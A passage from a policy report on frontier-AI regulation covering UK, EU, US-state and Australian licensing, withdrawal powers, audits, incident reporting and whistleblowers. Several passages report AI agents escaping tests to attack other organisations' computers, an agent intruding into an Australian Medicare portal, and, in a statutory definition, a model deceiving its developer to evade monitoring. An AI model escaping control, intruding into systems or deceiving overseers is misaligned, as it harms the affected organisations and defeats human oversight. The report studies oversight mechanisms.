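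Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reports that by September British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes broad powers to inspect companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. A foreign developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. As she describes it, the clause provides for supervision but does not require a licence before release. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine it and that Britain, which has no general-purpose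 model of its own, needs fast access to foreign ones. She cites research that found 7% of models were released later in Britain than in the United States, or were withheld from Britain. But this happened before the clause existed, so it is weak evidence of the clause's likely effect. The bill was due back in the House of Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

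Others wanted the government to go further. Earlier in October, before the clause appeared, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported a complaint from Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that ministers' latest promises placed no obligation on developers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed an amendment to the same bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. The government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* appeared. ControlAI backed the amendment, which, unlike ControlAI's American brief, sets out a procedure. The government would have to give data centre operators as much notice as possible, and they could challenge the decision in the High Court. But the notice would go to the operator, and a developer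 that only rents computers in the data centre might have no say.

### Objections to a licence

Even supporters of licensing worry that it could protect the largest companies from competition. Smith warned in 2024 that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few of them. Altman's 2023 testimony is open to suspicion for the same reason, since OpenAI was already ahead and could easily have afforded a licence. But licensing would probably add only a small barrier to frontier training, because a company that can raise enough money to train a frontier system can also pay for an application. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that only five to ten American companies made such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each.

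The danger is greater for smaller businesses. ControlAI's compute licence would apply to the owner of about a hundred chips, and its application licence would apply to a start-up that builds on someone else's model. Automatic approval for products similar to existing ones would help, but it would favour imitators over companies that try something new.

Another risk is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and academia, so a new agency would have to hire from the companies it regulates or depend on their advice. ControlAI would fund its agency through fees, like those drug makers pay the Food and Drug Administration, and expects this to encourage prompt decisions. The fees would also give the agency a financial reason to keep its biggest licence holders in business. Congress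 could weaken that incentive by setting the budget independently of the number of licences. Smith suggests the Department of Energy as a possible home for the agency, which would help with expertise because the department's national laboratories have their own scientists and computers. Outside reports are also a partial remedy for capture, because an agency finds it harder to overlook a fault when the person who found it can publish the evidence.

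The lack of agreed tests is a more basic problem. Smith says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy and points out that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety faults after release. He still wants licences to depend on rigorous evaluations, which would first require considerable research. The senators would gather test results before deciding what a licence should require. Another option is to set conditions on a company's conduct, such as how it protects its weights and vets its staff, which inspectors can check without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is. This works reasonably well for granting licences but helps less with urgent revocations, where the dispute is usually about what the model can do, as it was with Fable 5.

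A government could also use licences to reward friends and punish critics. The James Madison Institute's fear of a political choke point looks more serious since Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic. ControlAI would have the Senate confirm the agency's commissioners, stagger their terms and limit each party to a bare majority. These measures would do little if the president could dismiss commissioners at will, and ControlAI does not address whether the president could. Under the senators' bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but as a safeguard the change would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it.

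Supporters can reply that officials acted against Anthropic twice in 2026 without any licensing law. A statute would at least give a developer known criteria to point to in court. But neither ControlAI's scheme nor the senators' bill would remove the powers that Lutnick and Hegseth used. Under either, Commerce could still send an export-control letter to a developer that had met every condition.

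The constitutional objection is that a licence to release a model amounts to a licence to publish. Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which includes requiring official permission to speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled on this ground for Bernstein, the researcher who needed an export licence for his encryption program. It held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the decision does not bind other courts.

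The strength of the free-speech objection depends on what the licence covers. A developer that puts a whole model online is doing something close to what Bernstein wanted to do, which was to publish source code. But the panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads billions of weights in that way. A company that sells answers from its own servers does not publish the model, though its users may claim a right to receive the answers. The objection is weakest against a licence to run a data centre or train a model, because there is nothing to publish yet.

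Even a licence that restricts speech can be lawful if the procedure is strict enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board that wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and prove that the law did not protect the film. Any ban in the meantime had to be brief. Anthropic's bill is close to this model, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a release. Under ControlAI's proposal, the scheme's board could order the shutdown itself, and the developer would have to sue to challenge it.

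## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

A developer does not need a licence to release a frontier model in the European Union. But since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to demand, without first going to a judge, that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, gives the Commission this power, which it exercises mainly through its AI Office.

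The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and puts extra duties on the developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which is also ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure but can release the model without waiting for an answer, so the requirement works like registration. The Commission can act now against recent models such as Fable 5, but its powers over models that were on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

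### Who can bring a problem to the AI Office

Article 89 gives a right to complain to "downstream providers", which are companies that build their own AI system on a general-purpose model, such as a firm whose legal research tool runs on Claude. According to the article's text on ai-act-law.eu, a complaint must identify the developer's point of contact, describe the facts, and explain which provisions the developer has infringed and why. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) adds that the company must show that it qualifies as a downstream provider and give the Commission enough information to assess the claim. The Commission encourages supporting evidence but does not require it.

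A complaint can concern any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

Complainants must give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer can get access to the file to defend itself and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. A company that depends on the developer's model may therefore prefer not to complain.

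Many deployers do not have this right. A bank whose staff use a finished chatbot lacks it because the bank has built nothing on the model, and so does a competitor that doesn't build on the model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to the public but excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The bank and the competitor can still write to the AI Office, which may look into the matter on its own initiative.

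A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 90* lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert needs the votes of a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so at least 31 if all 60 seats are filled. An outsider's tip would gain credibility if the panel checked and adopted it, though assembling a majority may take too long in an emergency.

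Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must also tell the AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A jailbreak that researchers find in a test, as Amazon's did, would probably not count unless it led to such harm.

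The AI Office also runs a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) mentions engineers, contractors and compliance staff. Informants can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The inbox makes an anonymous report more useful as evidence, because officials can ask which test the informant means, when it took place and who saw the result.

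### From a request for information to a withdrawal

The Commission normally begins by using Article 91 to request the developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or misleading answers. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

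If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Evaluators' access can extend to the weights, the servers that run the model and everything the developer's employees can see. The European Commission may tell the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider the expert's contracts with this or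 any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. That should reveal whether the expert has recently worked for a rival, and the developer can also submit objections.

Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. If the developer later breaks them, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it closed. Anthropic's commitments to the US government in June had no comparable legal force.

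The most serious step comes under *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a developer to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

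Only the second of these measures depends on an evaluation. The Act sets no evidence threshold for taking a model off the market, although that is a far more severe measure than ordering a fix. EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably want strong evidence for a withdrawal. But developers would have more certainty if the Act stated this requirement.

In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also covers products that customers already have. The two differ little for a model on the developer's own servers, because blocking access achieves both.

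Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, so it does not need to switch the model off itself. A very rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep its model online, but it would risk further penalties and the loss of its European customers' confidence. A measure under the Act applies to the EU market, so customers elsewhere could keep their access, unlike in the Fable 5 shutdown.

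The Commission also has a faster option under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show one. This standard of proof is low, similar to the one that the US Supreme Court accepted in Montrym's case.

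### The developer's right to be heard

*Article 94*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, shows that most of the developer's procedural rights under the Act come from Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. That regulation deals with the safety of ordinary products such as toys and electrical goods. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

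CCIA Europe (2026), the European arm of the trade group that supported Anthropic in Washington, objected to the interim measures in draft. It said they went beyond the Act, gave developers no right to be heard, and could harm the many products that may depend on one model. The final regulation kept the power without adding a hearing, though Article 94 partly makes up for this by entitling the developer to a prompt hearing afterwards. The objection that the measures go beyond the Act is harder to answer. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act, one on conducting evaluations and the other on proceedings for fines, and neither mentions interim measures.

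Developers facing a fine have more rights. The Commission must send them its preliminary findings and give them at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages. They then get every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, apart from the authorities' internal papers. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document entirely if disclosing it would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

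These rules apply only to fines, although losing access to the European market could cost a developer far more. A developer facing withdrawal would have to rely on Article 94 and on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to be heard and to see their own file.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer would challenge a withdrawal through an ordinary action for annulment. It must bring the action within two months before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. Suing does not suspend the withdrawal, but the developer can ask the court to suspend it while the case continues.

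### Evidence the developer has not seen

The leading EU case on undisclosed evidence concerns terrorism sanctions. In 2001 the United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him because nobody had told him what the evidence was or given him a chance to answer it. The Commission then sent him a short summary of reasons, considered his reply and put him back on the list.

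In *Commission v. Kadi* (2013) the Court ruled for Kadi again. It held that the authority must prove its reasons if the person disputes them, and that at least one sufficient reason must rest on a solid factual basis. He had answered the allegations in detail, and the EU institutions had produced no evidence to support them. Later that year the Court applied the same principles to Fulmen, an Iranian company that the EU had accused of supplying equipment to a nuclear site.

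The judgment lets the authority show confidential evidence to the judges alone and explain why the other side may not see it. If the judges reject the explanation and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, they disregard it. If they accept the explanation, they may have the authority provide a summary of the evidence. They must also consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the other side could not answer it.

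The same principles would apply to a competitor's confidential report about a model. The Commission could protect the competitor's trade secrets, but it could not expect a court to accept the report untested. In *Ralls*, the American case about wind farms, the company had a right only to the unclassified evidence. The European approach gives better protection because evidence can carry less weight if it is kept secret.

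*Kadi* also limits the reasons for acting without warning. The Court accepted in 2008 that the authorities need not warn someone before first freezing his assets, because he could move the money. A developer can't gain much by learning in advance that the Commission intends to withdraw its model, so to act without warning the Commission would have to show that the model might cause serious harm during the ten working days. Even if the developer wins in court, the judgment may come too late to help. Kadi first won almost seven years after the freeze, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year.

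### A hypothetical complaint from a rival

Suppose a software company, Alder, sells a coding assistant that runs on a frontier model from another developer, Birch. Alder also sells a smaller model of its own. Alder complains to the AI Office that a series of prompts gets past Birch's safeguards and produces code for attacking hospital computers. It says that no other public model will produce this code and that Birch has known about the problem for weeks without acting. The prompts do work, but several other models, including Alder's, produce the same code. Birch learned of the problem two days before the complaint and is already testing a repair.

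The AI Office first checks that Alder is a downstream provider and has given reasons. Alder passes, because this check concerns the form of the complaint. Article 89 does not require Alder to mention its competing model, but Alder must give its name, so officials can easily find out about the model.

Birch answers the request for information with dated emails and test records, which show that the claim about what it knew is false. It has good reason to answer truthfully because a misleading answer could cost it up to 3% of its turnover. However, the Commission only has to tell Birch the purpose of the request. If officials do not describe the complaint, Birch may not realise that it should explain when it first heard of the problem.

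The model evaluation would immediately reveal an invented jailbreak. Here it confirms that the prompts work, which makes Alder look reliable, but it doesn't test the claim that no other model produces the code. Article 92 provides for an evaluation of the model concerned, so that claim goes unchallenged unless the evaluators choose to try the prompts on other models, or Birch does so and sends in the results, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings.

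The AI Office then holds a structured dialogue with Birch, which offers to install the repair within a week and have outside experts test it. The Commission makes the offer binding. The Commission has no good reason to withdraw the model, since attackers could get the same code elsewhere. If it had opened proceedings for a fine because of Alder's complaint, it would have had to let Alder comment before closing them. If it had issued preliminary findings that cited the complaint, Birch would have received a copy of the complaint with Alder's business secrets removed and could have answered every allegation.

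Alder has lost little, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers that mislead it in reply to a request but provides no fine for a false complaint. Birch would have to sue Alder under national law, for example for unfair competition.

The outcome could be different if the Commission treated the complaint as urgent. A working jailbreak and a reference to hospitals might be enough for a prima facie finding that Birch had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission could then keep the model off the market before anyone had compared it with others. Birch would get its hearing soon afterwards, but in the meantime Alder could sell its own model to Birch's customers. The Commission could make the comparison even in an emergency, because running the same prompts on a few competing models takes hours.

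### What the Commission has done since August

By early December 2026, the only publicly known formal steps were requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate information about their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

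Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request for some AI systems. Article 91 has no such exception for models and requires the developer to supply the information, so the title probably doesn't make a reply optional.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". He was answering a question about AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests and attacked other organisations' computers. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

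In October Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin (2026) recounts this report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* but could not confirm it independently. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents, some of which it had learned of from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said requests for information always come first and investigations could follow.

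The Commission may face a legal challenge if it goes further. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents for that reason. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. It is sensible for the law to aim at this, since an attack is no less harmful because the model is unreleased. But the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, and a model does not clearly enter the market by breaking into another company's computers.

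Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. According to Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November. They asked for the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the developers' own declarations.

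## Auditors, incident reports and whistleblowers

The European Commission can test a model itself before deciding whether to withdraw it. American states rely more on auditors hired by the developer, the developer's reports of its own accidents, and employees who come forward. A licensing authority would need the same evidence. So far the states mainly use it to impose fines. A bill in Congress sets out a detailed plan for using it to suspend a model, but the bill has not become law.

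### Who checks the auditors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement from January 2028 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

California enacted two related laws in September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would license such organisations federally. Its sponsors include the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and it was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency,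 Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026).

| | Who approves the auditor | Who pays | Where to report misconduct | How the auditor loses its status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | The developer | No dedicated channel | It has no official status to lose |
| California AB 1405 | A state agency registers auditors without endorsing them | Usually the company under audit | A state website, open to any individual | The agency removes it after written notice and a chance to respond |
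| California SB 813 | The same agency designates verifiers | The company under assessment may pay | No channel of its own | The agency must write the procedure by 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A new under secretary of commerce licenses verifiers | The developer hires the verifier | No complaints channel among the required licensing rules | The under secretary must revoke the licence on certain findings |

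Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but no official checks that they do. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Neither rule stops a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. Because the developer writes that framework itself, a company that promises little can get a clean report, while a rival that sets a stricter target can get a critical one for missing it.

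State officials also see less than the auditor does. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer then receives the report, removes trade secrets and sensitive security details, and has 30 days to publish the rest and send it to the state. Officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy. Officials considering a suspension might need the passages that explain how a safeguard fails, which a developer would have good security reasons to remove.

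### California's register and its verifiers

From January 2029, only auditors on the state's register may sell or carry out audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must supply its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedures, but doesn't have to pass a test. The state must say prominently on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

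Any individual can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and an auditing firm may not punish its employees for doing so. The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate and remove the auditor, but must first give written reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. An accused auditor will therefore have better protection than Anthropic had in June. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates the complaint.

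The law forbids auditors from assessing their own work or auditing a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from doing so only during the audit.

SB 813 sets a higher standard, because an applicant for designation as a verifier must show the agency its qualifications and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other failings. But CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the law does not require developers to use a verifier.

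The legal benefit of using a verifier also shrank as the bill progressed. At first, a certificate would have been a defence in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. Legislators reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the final law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment, but it also makes a certificate from a lenient verifier less valuable.

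California's register does not fill the gap in Illinois. It opens a year after the Illinois audits begin, and an auditor removed from it could apparently keep working under the Illinois act. A developer might find it hard to argue that such an auditor had demonstrated competence, but no Illinois official has to approve the developer's choice of auditor.

### A federal licence for verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require licences for the organisations that assess AI developers, but not for the developers themselves. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous three years, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier.

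The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact it first.

The bill defines a level of risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The average loss is $100 million a year, and a popular model could easily bring its users more than that. The verifier could then approve a risk that many people would find alarming. The definition also gives no method for weighing deaths against commercial benefits.

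Under the bill, the under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods have become obsolete or the verifier is no longer independent of the AI industry. The under secretary must also revoke the licence if the models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the verifier shows that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out.

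Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers who are held accountable for real-world results will keep pace with the science better than a testing method fixed by statute. Competition could also reward leniency, since the developer chooses which verifier to hire. The threat of revocation is meant to counter this, but catastrophes are rare, and a lenient verifier might work for years before one exposed its mistakes. A verifier worried about losing its licence can protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, and officials may then struggle to pick out the warning that matters.

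The verifiers might also lack reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June critique of another proposed federal framework, warned that third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would give the new under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. A critical post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, points out that the bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions, but then assigns the official a long list of duties.

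A verifier would at least hold a federal licence, so section 558(c) would normally protect it against revocation without warning.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How quickly a developer must report an incident

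California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers. The New York act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also register with the state by 1 January through a new online portal. DIGIT, a new state office, will enforce the act. It will review developers' safety frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate AI systems independently.

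Illinois has the same 72-hour limit but shortens it to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act uses both figures. In June its sponsors had proposed 15 days for ordinary incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

A short reporting deadline gets officials involved while they can still limit the damage, but the first report will often be incomplete or wrong. Illinois allows for this by letting the developer file an amended report. An authority that suspended a model based on the first report would be acting on the developer's early guess about what happened.

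Illinois's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running when the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer that monitors its models badly may report much later than a careful one and still meet the deadline. Members of the public can also report incidents, which is a partial remedy, but officials can choose whether to read those reports, while they must review the ones from developers.

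### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) got into an Australian government health website, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government later called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A review led by the prime minister's department made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines.

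Until a developer reports an intrusion like this, a regulator that depends on reports may not know there is anything to investigate. It can't warn other agencies to look for the same agent, and by the time it asks for server logs, the operators may have deleted them. When the report arrives, officials have to start from the developer's account, because only the developer has had time to examine the incident. Late reporting also makes it harder to compare companies, because a developer with no incidents on file may be safe or may not have reported its incidents.

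A 72-hour deadline alone might not have solved the problem. Under the Illinois act, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

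An agent that broke into a statistics portal without injuring anyone would meet the definition only if it had also deceived its developer in this way. The threshold for catastrophe is also high. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act as closely modelled on the laws in California and New York.

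The FRONTIER Act has a broader definition. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online analysis of the bill, points out that three of its four triggers require no harm. One of these is losing control of a model. That would probably cover an agent that entered a government website against its developer's wishes, but the bill does not define loss of control, and a developer could blame a faulty instruction.

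On 10 November Australia's government announced that it would legislate on frontier AI models. Companies that want to operate these models in the country would have to secure them, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly and adapt as the standards change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The announcement did not include a draft law, define "rapidly" or specify which companies the law would cover.

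The government has not settled whether it can use a company's own report against that company. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict the use of voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement. The review recommended exploring something similar, and the government accepted its recommendations, but the announcement about the new law did not mention such protections. They are a reasonable way to get earlier reports, like the liability limits that US officials sought in November. Without them, licensing could discourage reporting further, because a developer that might lose its right to operate has more reason to stay quiet than one that risks a fine. But if the protections are too broad, a developer could stop the regulator from acting on a serious fault by reporting it. A sensible compromise would protect the report but let officials use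 evidence they gather independently.

### What protects an employee who speaks up

An employee may know about an incident that the developer has decided not to report. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with power over them at work. If the developer punishes them for reporting, they can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer has to present clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

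Illinois uses almost the same definition of a protected employee, but its new act offers a weaker remedy. The act sets penalties for some violations but not for retaliation, and it creates no right to sue. An employee who lost their job would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force.

Illinois also seems to have made a drafting error. The act exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, but Section 30 doesn't cover employees, whose protections are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators must have intended, but an anxious employee may not want to rely on that.

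Both states require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In Illinois, directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except for anyone accused in a report. Connecticut's law on internal reporting and whistleblowers is narrower, according to Tam.

The special protections in California and Illinois do not cover an engineer outside the safety team who sees an alarming test result, although general whistleblower laws may. The EU's whistleblower channel is open to more people, including contractors. The state protections also cover only certain types of danger. A minor jailbreak like the one Amazon found would probably not count as a catastrophic risk, so an employee who reported it would need to show that the developer had broken the act in some other way.

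Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, in May 2025. It would let AI workers who suffer retaliation complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department is slow to decide, go to federal court. Congress had evidently not passed it by June 2026, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors appear to have dropped that section, since the bill's official summary does not mention it. Their bill would give the government more reports from developers and auditors, but it would add no protection for employees who could reveal that those reports are false.

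### What happened to a complaint from inside OpenAI

Grassley's bill followed a complaint about OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from taking concerns to federal authorities and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed some restrictive terms from its exit agreements.

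The SEC rarely confirms or denies an investigation, so outsiders can't easily tell what it did with the complaint. Grassley wrote to Altman asking for information about the agreements and introduced his bill the following year. The complaint therefore had a visible effect on Congress, though it led to a proposal rather than a sanction.

It also shows that what a report can achieve depends on which authority receives it. The whistleblowers could go to the SEC because securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to contact it. Those rules let the SEC penalise a company for silencing its staff, but they don't let it decide whether a model is safe. A nuclear worker, by contrast, can take a safety concern to a regulator that can close the plant.

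### Fines, and one power to suspend

California and Illinois enforce their laws with financial penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers gives the same figures for New York, and reports that the state can also take action against companies that fail to register. A spokesperson would not explain how that would work.

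From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must file a disclosure statement, covering matters such as ownership and contact details, and pay a fee. Unlike a licence, the registration cannot be withdrawn by the agency because a model is dangerous. A developer that never filed would face a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one per cent of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

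An Illinois report could still lead indirectly to a shutdown. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, and the act does not require them to tell the developer. If a report reached the Commerce Department, it could prompt an export-control letter like Lutnick's.

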